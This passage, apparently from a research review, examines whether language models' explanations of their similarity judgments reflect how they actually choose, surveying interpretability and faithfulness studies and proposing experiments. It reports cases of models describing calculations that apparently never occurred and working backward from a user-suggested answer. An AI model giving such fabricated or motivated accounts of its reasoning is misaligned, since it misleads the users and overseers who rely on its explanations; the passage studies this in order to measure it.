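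If the related questions are so similar that the model answers "drum" to all of them, observers who know only the first answer will predict well, and seeing the reason won't help them. The most useful questions are those where a reason based on loudness and one based on the phrase "thundering drums" lead to different predictions. An explosion, for example, is as loud as thunder but doesn't appear in that phrase.

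### Training a model to use known weights

The tests so far have to infer what drove an answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided much of this difficulty by choosing the factors themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions for 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features, such as ceiling height, and chose whichever option had the larger total:

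score = Σ (weight × value of the feature)

Suppose an agent gives loudness a weight of 80 and brightness of tone a weight of −30, with both attributes measured from 0 to 1. A drum with loudness 0.9 and brightness 0.2 scores 66, and a flute with loudness 0.3 and brightness 0.8 scores 0, so the agent picks the drum.

The models saw 50 choices by each agent but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make new choices and estimated from these the weights it was really using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each feature. It couldn't look back at its choices, and common sense couldn't help, since an agent was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. These are the correlations:

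| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights it reported and weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original, untrained model and weights the trained model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row rules out good guessing, so the trained models' reports contained information about how they chose. However, a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

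Training on accurate reports also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. When the models chose for 100 new agents, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could have helped more here, because the weights weren't random. If a model chooses cereal for a character using common ideas about what people like, the same ideas will help it guess the weights it used.

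*Self-Interpretability* is strong evidence that models can report something about their decisions, but it is less clear how they do it. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that self-explanations are unlikely to involve real introspection, because a model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no separate information about that process. Plunkett and colleagues' results in *Self-Interpretability* count against the view that self-reports only repeat common ideas, but not necessarily against this argument. The researchers say that training a model to choose in a certain way may also have given it a tendency to describe itself correctly, without introspection.

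The same design would suit cross-domain questions. Researchers could train a model to match things with instruments using random weights on five of Liu and Lupyan's scales, such as silent/loud and weak/strong, then ask it for the weights. This would show whether the model can report which qualities it uses, but not whether it does so when someone just asks "Why?" Plunkett and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether models can report a specific influence when prompted and whether they mention it on their own.

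### Comparing an explanation with the model's internal steps

Researchers can sometimes look at the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes the company's research on how concepts inside Claude 3.5 Haiku combine to produce an answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out its last digit, then combined them. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

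Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but have to learn to do it without them. The same could be true of judging similarity.

The addition example also shows a weakness in the behavioral tests. If we change 59 to 58, the answer falls to 94, as the school method predicts. The model's explanation would pass a counterfactual test and help an observer predict the model's other sums, even though the model doesn't use the school method.

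Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may or may not match how they reached the answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched its written ones. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which Anthropic's researchers found no trace. And when a user suggested an answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead there. The missing calculation may still have happened, because Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. It also takes a few hours of human effort to understand the computation the method does capture for a prompt of a few dozen words, so researchers can't yet check thousands of explanations this way.

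We can test for the same behavior in similarity questions by adding "I think it might be a cymbal" to the prompt. If the model changes its answer from "drum" to "cymbal" and writes that thunder is a sudden crash, its explanation is sensible but leaves out the suggestion that changed the answer. Control prompts without the suggestion would show how often the model says "cymbal" anyway.

### Why the results differ

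The favorable and unfavorable findings come from different kinds of question:

| Study | Favorable finding | Unfavorable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Matton and colleagues | Models mention influential factors more often than others, on average | They never mention some of the most influential ones |
| Mayne and colleagues | Models can nearly always name a change that would reverse their answer | They rarely find the smallest one |
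| Kalyvas and colleagues | Large models can reverse their own labels with small edits | Reasons can become more human without becoming more faithful |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Models can report weights that they couldn't have guessed | The reports are only moderately accurate without further training |
| Anthropic | Some written reasoning matches the internal steps | Some describes steps that apparently never happened |

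Models do well when general knowledge is enough to produce a correct explanation, as when "dull" has to become "enjoyable", but worse when the explanation depends on something peculiar to the model, such as the price at which its judgment of a house changes. The main exception is Plunkett and colleagues' result, which came from models that had just been trained on thousands of relevant choices.

Explanations also seem better at naming factors that matter than at including all of them. Reading "because both are loud" can often help an observer predict better, even if the explanation leaves out the phrase "thundering drums". But a test for omissions will give the same explanation a poor score.

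It is hard to say how newer models would do. The most recent models tested, such as o3, have since had several successors. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models did much better, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. The oldest model scored highest in Matton and colleagues' study.

### Limits of the tests

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) argues that most tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they look only at a model's output. A model could pass by being consistent about a false reason, as Claude was about the school method. Parcalabescu and Frank add that such tests can't establish whether any single explanation is faithful.

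The evidence needed to test an explanation depends on what the researcher wants to know. A claim that a model relies on loudness is partly a claim about what it would answer if the loudness changed, and researchers can settle that part by changing the loudness and observing the answer. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness in these terms. But a claim that the model judges similarity by the same process as people needs evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's researchers found evidence of this kind for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Researchers could similarly suppress the concept of loudness while the model answers the question about thunder.

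Edits can also make a question unnatural. "Silent thunder" is close to a contradiction, and a model may answer differently because the phrase is strange. Researchers can address this by using variations that people would recognize, such as distant thunder or a thunderclap overhead, and by including an equally strange control edit, such as "square thunder". Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o write realistic edits, which makes large tests possible, but they report that it sometimes made mistakes.

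Different tests can give different results for the same explanation. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) studied whether adding explained examples to a prompt makes a model more accurate. They compared explanations by people, by the model itself and by another model, using four models and six sets of questions. The model's own explanations generally helped least reliably. The researchers then scored these explanations for faithfulness with two published tests, which gave conflicting results for roughly half of them.

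Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set the pass marks. One test averages three scores, and they counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the other test had passed half of the explanations, two unrelated tests would also disagree 50% of the time (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5), so these tests may have little in common.

The second test rewrites the explanation to support another answer and puts it in the prompt. If the model then gives that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. For the drum, this would mean showing the model an argument for a cymbal and seeing whether it switches. A switch shows that the model follows explanations it reads, but not that it described its own choice correctly.

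When Dhaini and colleagues kept only the explanations that scored highest, average accuracy rose by about one percentage point with either test. But for Mistral-7B on math problems, accuracy fell by about 6 points with the first test and 41 with the second. Dhaini and colleagues recommend reporting disagreement between tests as uncertainty in the measurement. For similarity explanations, a researcher could run the counterfactual and prediction tests on the same answers and publish both results.

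A more basic problem is that several kinds of similarity can each be enough to produce an answer. If both the sound of thunder and the phrase "thundering drums" lead to "drum", removing one leaves the other. The way around this is to remove them separately and then together, as in this invented example:

| Question asks about | Similar sound? | Word "thunder"? | Answers of "drum" |
|---|---|---|---|
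| Thunder | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Thunder so distant that you can barely hear it | No | Yes | 85% |
| A deep, rolling noise from the sky during a storm | Yes | No | 80% |
| A faint glow in the sky during a storm | No | No | 20% |

Quietening the thunder causes a drop of only 5 points, so the explanation "because both are loud" would fail an ordinary counterfactual test of faithfulness. But the third row shows that the sound is enough without the word, and the fourth shows that the answer mostly disappears without either. The sound therefore influenced the answer but was not the only reason for it. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with correlated factors and suggest that future work change several at once.

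An explanation can also name the right category of similarity but the wrong feature. Suppose the model matches a drum to another item because both rumble, but writes that both are loud. The explanation fails a test that varies loudness, yet a rater who codes both rumbling and loudness as perceptual would still record the correct category. Researchers estimating how often the model uses each category should therefore vary all the perceptual features they can think of before deciding that an explanation names the wrong category. But passing the loudness test doesn't show that the similarity was perceptual, because loudness can also be an abstract quality.

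None of these studies tested cross-domain questions, so their results may not carry over. Kalyvas and colleagues used tasks with two possible labels and warn that their findings may not apply to open-ended ones. A film review also contains the evidence for its label, while the question about thunder contains almost no evidence for its answer. Because no single instrument is correct, we expect small changes in wording to alter the model's choice more often. That would raise the control rate and make a real effect harder to detect.

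Plunkett and colleagues' experiment offers some reassurance, because the models could report part of what guided their choices even though there is no right answer to which condo Macbeth would prefer. But the researchers gave the models the five features and asked for a number for each. When someone asks why thunder would be a drum, the model has to decide which features to mention, and the explanations in Matton and colleagues' study went wrong at that step.

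## Finding the kind of similarity without asking the model

The tests of faithfulness so far start from a reason the model has written. Researchers can also use a model's choices or internal states to estimate which kinds of similarity guide its answers, and then check its stated reasons against the estimate.

### Forced choices

The simplest way to compare two kinds of similarity is to have a model choose between them. If it must choose whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat" and picks "rat", it gave type more weight than association, whatever reason it would give.

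Linhardt and colleagues found that example in a larger dataset of judgments by 1,322 people. They compared 32 small and mid-sized models with the majority choice on 2,539 triplets, each made up of a word and two options. In many triplets, one option has nothing to do with the first word, so two kinds of similarity don't compete. For "waterwheel", the options were "watermill" and "fingerlike". A model that notices any relation will get this right, so the models' high scores are weak evidence of which relations they use.

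The suggestion that people sometimes choose by association and models more often by type rests on three examples, and Linhardt and colleagues call for a larger, quantitative test. One of the examples is doubtful. For "surfboard", people chose "pier" and the models chose "toothbrush". The researchers count "toothbrush" as a choice by type, but a toothbrush isn't much like a surfboard. Both names are compound words, so the form of the words may have influenced the models more than the type of thing.

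Those choices came from the models' internal representations, and a model's written choices can differ. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, agreed with people on 80% of triplets when its choices were taken from its representations, but on only 44% when it answered in writing. For Llama-3.1-8B, both figures were 82%. A test of explanations should use written answers, since those are what the model explains. It should also randomize the order of the options, as the researchers did. In this dataset, people's choice was the first option 70% of the time, so a model that always picked the first option would agree with people that often.

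Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested more systematically whether models judge similarity by kind or by size. They used 46 roughly round objects, 25 manufactured and 21 fruits or vegetables, with similar sizes in both groups. An orange, for instance, is the same kind of thing as a pumpkin but closer in size to a baseball. When the prompt asked only which item was "most similar", the three models mostly chose by kind, and Gemma 2 9B showed no detectable tendency to choose by size.

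This fits the idea that models favor type, but it isn't evidence that people differ from them. The people in the study judged by size or by kind as instructed, so we don't know which they would have used without instructions. The study also compared kind with size rather than with association, so the question about cats and meowing remains open.

*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) has a useful template for the missing test. Each item pairs a word such as "cat" with three others: one from the same category, one thematically related ("milk") and one unrelated. The paper reports how often the same-category word beats both others (a third of the time by chance) and how often it beats each one separately (half the time by chance). The comparison with the unrelated word shows whether the model can do the task at all. The paper also reports the average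 margin between the same-category and thematic words, which would show whether a model's preference is slight or strong.

A cross-domain version could use a question such as "If a bear were a beverage, which would it be?" and offer one answer for each kind of similarity.

| Option | Kind of similarity |
|---|---|
| Beer | Phonological association, since the words sound alike |
| Whiskey | Abstract alignment, since both are strong |
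| Hot chocolate | Perceptual similarity, since both are brown |
| Lemonade | None |

If a model usually picks "beer" on items like this but explains its choices by color or strength, its explanations are suspect.

The weakness is that the researcher chooses the options. Beer may win because it is the first drink that comes to mind, and hot chocolate may lose because the color match is poor. By pairing strong examples of one kind of similarity with weak examples of another, a researcher could get almost any result. People should therefore rate beforehand how well each option matches in its own way, and the researcher should keep only items whose options have close ratings. Even then, a forced choice shows only which kind of similarity won, not whether the others contributed or what the model does when it can give any answer.

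### Predicting a model's answers from independent measures

Regression avoids this problem because it uses the model's free answers. Liu and Lupyan used it to estimate how much each measure of similarity contributed to people's answers, and the same analysis would work for a model:

1. Ask the model questions about animals, jobs and instruments, sampling each at least 20 times without asking for reasons.
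2. In separate conversations, ask for examples of each domain to find out which items the model names by default.
3. For each question, measure how similar every possible answer is to the item in the question: in sensory profile, on the abstract scales, and by word association.
4. Use half of the questions to estimate how much weight the model gives to each measure.
5. For each answer in the other half, calculate which measure contributed most, and compare it with the reason the model gives.

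One standard way to estimate the weights is to give each possible answer *j* a score and turn the scores into probabilities:

score*ⱼ* = Σ (weight × measure)

P(*j*) = exp(score*ⱼ*) / Σ exp(score)

The second sum runs over all the possible answers. Suppose there are only three instruments and two measures, and that 0 is an average degree of similarity. The last two columns give the probabilities for a model that weights the senses at 1.0 and abstract qualities at 0.2, and for a model with the opposite weights:

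| Answer for thunder | Sensory similarity | Abstract similarity | Model that favors the senses | Model that favors abstract qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum | 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 36% |
| Organ | 0.5 | 1.2 | 29% | 59% |
| Flute | −1.0 | −1.0 | 4% | 5% |

The regression finds the weights that make the answers most probable. The second model still answers "drum" about a third of the time. For that answer, sensory similarity contributes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 to the score and abstract similarity contributes 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the model explains that thunder sounds like a drum, its explanation doesn't match the regression, because abstract similarity contributed slightly more.

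Over many questions, these patterns would be informative:

| What the model's reasons mostly cite | Largest weight in the regression | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Looks or sounds | Sensory similarity | The regression supports the reasons |
| Looks or sounds | Word association | The reasons probably describe the pair, not how the model chose it |
| Abstract qualities | Abstract similarity | The regression supports the reasons |
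| Anything | How often the model names the item by default | The model mostly repeats favorite answers and justifies them afterwards |

The weights and the reasons should come from different questions. Checking that perceptual reasons go with pairs that look or sound alike isn't enough, because a model that chose "drum" by default could still cite the shared sound when asked to explain its answer, and its reasons would pass the check.

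*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) applied much the same logic to models' decisions. It fitted a statistical model to the choices of four families of language models, with and without reasoning before the answer. The statistical model predicted new choices well, but the attribute a language model named as its reason matched the one the statistical model identified as the driver only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from the statistical model, since it identifies the driver of the choice it predicts, which isn't always the choice the language model made. The result still suggests that we shouldn't assume stated reasons and fitted weights will agree.

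Plunkett and colleagues showed that regression can recover the weights a model has learned, but every option in their experiment listed the five features that mattered. In a comparison of thunder and drums, researchers have to guess which features matter, and a regression can only find the influences they measured.

Each measure must also capture the kind of similarity it is meant to capture. Sensory similarity didn't predict how many people gave the same answer, even though people often gave perceptual reasons, so a low sensory weight for a model could just mean that the measure is poor. As a control, researchers can tell the model to pick the instrument that sounds most like each thing and run the regression again. If the sensory weight doesn't rise, the measure can't detect sensory choices, and its low weight in the main test doesn't show that the model ignored sensory similarity.

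Word association is also difficult because the association random walk includes thematic links. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* prompts a language model, DeepSeek-V4, to rate each pair of words separately for taxonomic similarity and thematic relatedness, after writing a two-sentence reason. Researchers could adapt the prompt to separate thematic links from links through language. But ratings from a language model might predict another model's answers well because the two models share the same habits, so ratings from people would be safer.

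Finally, similarity measures tend to rise and fall together. Things that sound alike often occur in the same phrases. If two measures have a correlation of *r*, the uncertainty (variance) of each weight grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*²)

When two measures have a correlation of 0.43, as Liu and Lupyan found for embeddings and the random walk, a researcher needs about 1.2 times as many questions to estimate their weights as precisely as if the measures were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the researcher needs about 5.3 times as many. Choosing questions where the measures disagree reduces the number needed, but those questions are less typical.

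### Whether models share people's sense of the senses

The sensory measure in such a regression is based on people's ratings, and a model's ratings may differ. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, and compared their ratings with people's.

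Eleven of the scales are the Lancaster norms that Liu and Lupyan used, six for the senses and five for parts of the body. The other seven come from the Glasgow norms and cover qualities such as good or bad, exciting or calm, and large or small. The table shows the number of scales on which a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another:

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | Sensory (6 scales) | Motor (5 scales) |
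|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did best on qualities that don't refer directly to the senses or the body. On the scale from bad to good, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93. The researchers found much the same pattern after controlling for how concrete the words were.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision. A scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that improvement, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. They treat this as a pilot analysis because GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the companies don't publish enough about training to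 isolate the effect of images. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't take images, performed comparably to GPT-4 in the same study, so images are probably not essential for this level of agreement with people.

When the researchers asked the models how much they experience something by seeing or touching it, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience it, so the ratings are the models' estimates of human experience. A model that explains its choice of a drum by saying "thunder sounds like a drum" is probably also describing what people hear.

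### Recovering dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Both regression and rating scales require researchers to decide in advance which qualities matter. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, instead recovered the qualities from choices. They gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which can process images, three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets drawn from 1,854 objects, the same number that people had judged in an earlier study. The method has five steps:

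1. Give each object a list of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. Each position in the list is a dimension that has no meaning yet.
2. Calculate how similar two objects are by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results.
3. Turn the similarities into a prediction. The more similar two objects are, the more likely it is that the third is the odd one out.
4. Adjust the numbers until the predictions fit the actual choices, with no negative numbers and a penalty that pushes most numbers toward zero.
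5. Look at the objects with the highest numbers on each dimension and name what they have in common.

For objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *k* is the odd one out is

P(*k* is odd) = exp(*xᵢ*·*xⱼ*) / [exp(*xᵢ*·*xⱼ*) + exp(*xᵢ*·*xₖ*) + exp(*xⱼ*·*xₖ*)]

Here *xᵢ*·*xⱼ* is the similarity from step 2. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 from the human data. The dimensions predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new triplets and 63.4% of Gemini's, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The models' choices were not fully consistent, so even a perfect method would have reached only about 65% and 74%, respectively.

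The dimensions can also show what drove a particular choice. Suppose, in an invented example, that three dimensions turn out to mean food, vehicle and red:

| Object | Food | Vehicle | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Banana | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The formula gives a 63% chance that the fire engine is the odd one out. Without the food dimension, that falls to 15%, and the banana becomes the likely odd one out because it isn't red. Without the red dimension, the fire engine's chance rises to 83%. Food therefore mattered most to the choice, and color made it less likely. Du and colleagues used this method to find cases where people and models chose differently because they relied on different dimensions. For example, a person might choose by redness where GPT-3.5 chose by meaning.

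This is close to what we need to check explanations. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to answer first "and then explain in detail", so each choice came with a stated reason. Their analysis uses only the choices, but someone could remove one dimension at a time to find which matters most to a choice, then check whether it fits the stated reason.

Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in all three sets. Those for white, red, black and several shapes appeared only in the human data. Gemini had some shape dimensions but lacked specific colors.

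Part of this gap comes from the task. People saw photographs, while GPT-3.5 read each object's name and a short definition, which would seldom mention color. GPT-3.5 agreed with people more when it received descriptions of the particular images. McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, also found many dimensions shared by people and GPT-3.5. But when they added GPT-3.5's responses to the human data, the representations diverged from those based on people alone, so the two sets of judgments aren't interchangeable.

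The names of the dimensions are the researchers' interpretation. Ten researchers on the paper suggested a one- or two-word label for the objects at the top of each dimension, and the lead authors chose the final name. If the top objects are a pan, a spatula and an oven, the dimension could mean "kitchen tools", which is taxonomic, or "things you find in a kitchen", which is thematic. The numbers would be the same under either name, so this method can't separate taxonomic from thematic similarity, two of the relations that matter most here, unless the objects include things that share a scene but not a type. The method also uses concrete objects, whereas cross-domain questions involve things like jobs and weather.

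Researchers can apply the approach to cross-domain answers by asking, for example, whether a flute or a drum is more like thunder. The number of judgments needed is manageable for models. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Studdiford and colleagues estimated that 128 objects and 30 dimensions require about 128 × 30 × log₂(128), or 26,900, judgments. They collected 35,000 from each of 77 open models. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without this training, while the number of parameters and training on images had limited influence. This is further reason to doubt that adding images to training would be enough to make a model judge similarity as people do.

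### What this means for perceptual reasons

A perceptual reason from a model trained on text deserves more suspicion than an abstract one, because in both sets of results models resembled people less on sensory qualities than on non-sensory ones. The scales on which they did best, such as bad to good, are similar to those Liu and Lupyan used to measure abstract alignment.

The Lancaster scales measure how strongly people experience something through each sense. A model could misjudge this and still know that thunder rumbles, so the suspicion isn't disproof. Marjieh and colleagues found that models given pitch and loudness values in writing could rate differences in them much as people do, so text evidently contains a good deal of information about the senses.

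A sorter can't tell from an explanation where its information came from. Writers use words like "boom" and "roll" for both thunder and drums, so a model could connect the two through this shared vocabulary and then explain, correctly, that they sound alike. That reason would belong in the perceptual category even if the link behind the answer was closer to word association. People have heard both, so the same explanation from them is more likely to reflect a memory of the sounds.

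Researchers could test models on pairs whose likeness people can hear but seldom write about, such as the hum of a refrigerator and a low note on a bassoon. If a model matches such pairs as people do, the perceptual reasons it gives are more credible. If it succeeds only on familiar comparisons like thunder and drums, it is probably relying on written descriptions. Many current models also process images and sound, so results may differ between models.

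### Intervening on a model's internal states

A model's choices show which answers it prefers, but different internal processes can lead to the same choices. Researchers with access to a model's internals can change part of its computation and see whether the answer changes. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) did this in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* to separate the effect of taxonomy from that of other kinds of similarity.

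They used questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The word "daxable" is made up, so a model has to infer the answer from how dogs and corgis are related. It could reason that a corgi is a kind of dog, or just that corgis and dogs are similar. Category membership and similarity don't always match. On a measure built from people's odd-one-out choices, birds are more similar to bees (0.92) than to penguins (0.82), although only penguins are birds.

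The researchers tested four models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. The models answered mostly by taxonomy and were right on 79–85% of these pairs. But their probability of answering "yes" also rose with similarity, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. For example, they were more likely to extend a property from birds to eagles than to penguins.

The researchers then looked for the part of the model responsible. Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

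1. Form a hypothesis about the computation. Here, it is that the model internally works out whether B is a kind of A, and answers "yes" or "no" accordingly.
2. Take two questions that differ on this point, such as one about birds and robins (yes) and one about birds and orchids (no).
3. Run both through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes at each step, at one place in the computation.
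4. Find the combination of these numbers that carries the yes-or-no information. A training procedure searches for it, because the information is usually spread over many numbers.
5. Copy only that part from the orchid question into the robin question, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model now answers "no".
6. Repeat this with new pairs and count how often the answer comes out as the hypothesis predicts.

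As a control, the researchers used the training procedure to try to make the model produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". The success rate was always lower, so the method wasn't just forcing the model to give any answer they wanted. The swap worked best around the last word of the second item (the robins), in the early to middle part of the computation.

The most important test used only pairs on which taxonomy and similarity disagree, such as birds with penguins and birds with bees. If the part they had found carried only taxonomic information, the swap should have worked as well on these pairs as on the others. It didn't:

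| Model | Success on all kinds of pairs | Success on pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 67% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models' representations. That seems right, but the success rates are still above the 50% expected from guessing, so the taxonomic information isn't lost. The size of the drop depends on the measure of similarity, and was only 3 to 5 points with a measure based on how words occur in text. The models also make more mistakes on pairs that disagree, which would lower the success rate even for a perfect swap.

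For cross-domain answers, the hypothesis could be that the model works out whether two things sound alike. The question would be whether an instrument is a good match for something, answered "yes" or "no". The researcher would need pairs that separate sound from association, like these invented ones:

| | Often mentioned together | Seldom mentioned together |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound alike** | Thunder and a drum | A bee and a kazoo |
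| **Don't sound alike** | An angel and a harp | Snow and a trumpet |

The training procedure would first use only pairs like thunder and a drum or snow and a trumpet, where the two kinds of similarity agree, so the part of the computation it finds could track sound, association or both. Testing that part on the bee and the angel, where the two kinds disagree, would show which. If swapping it makes the model accept the kazoo and reject the harp, it tracks sound. If swapping it has the opposite effect, it tracks association, and a model that explains such answers by sound is probably giving an unfaithful reason.

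The researcher could also ask for an explanation while the swap is in place. Suppose that removing the information about sound changes the model's answer from "drum" to "harp". If the model then stops citing sound, its explanations depend on the same information as its answers. If it claims that thunder sounds like a harp, its explanations and answers depend on different information.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained their method on 3,000 questions, but Liu and Lupyan's third experiment has only 417 rated pairs. Unlike the question of whether a corgi is a dog, the question of how much a bee sounds like a kazoo has no single correct answer, so people would have to rate thousands of pairs for sound alone. The method also requires a model whose internals researchers can change, which rules out the leading commercial models for anyone outside the companies that make them.

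A successful swap shows that one part of the computation can change the answer, but not that it is the only part that can. A model might link thunder and drums through sound in one place and through a phrase in another, and the researcher would find only the link they were testing for. A failed swap is even harder to interpret, because the method may have been too weak. When Studdiford and colleagues tried to make models judge by size or by kind, changing the prompt worked better than any of their three methods for changing the models' internal states. If an intervention can't make a model attend to size, its failure to change an answer doesn't show that size was irrelevant.
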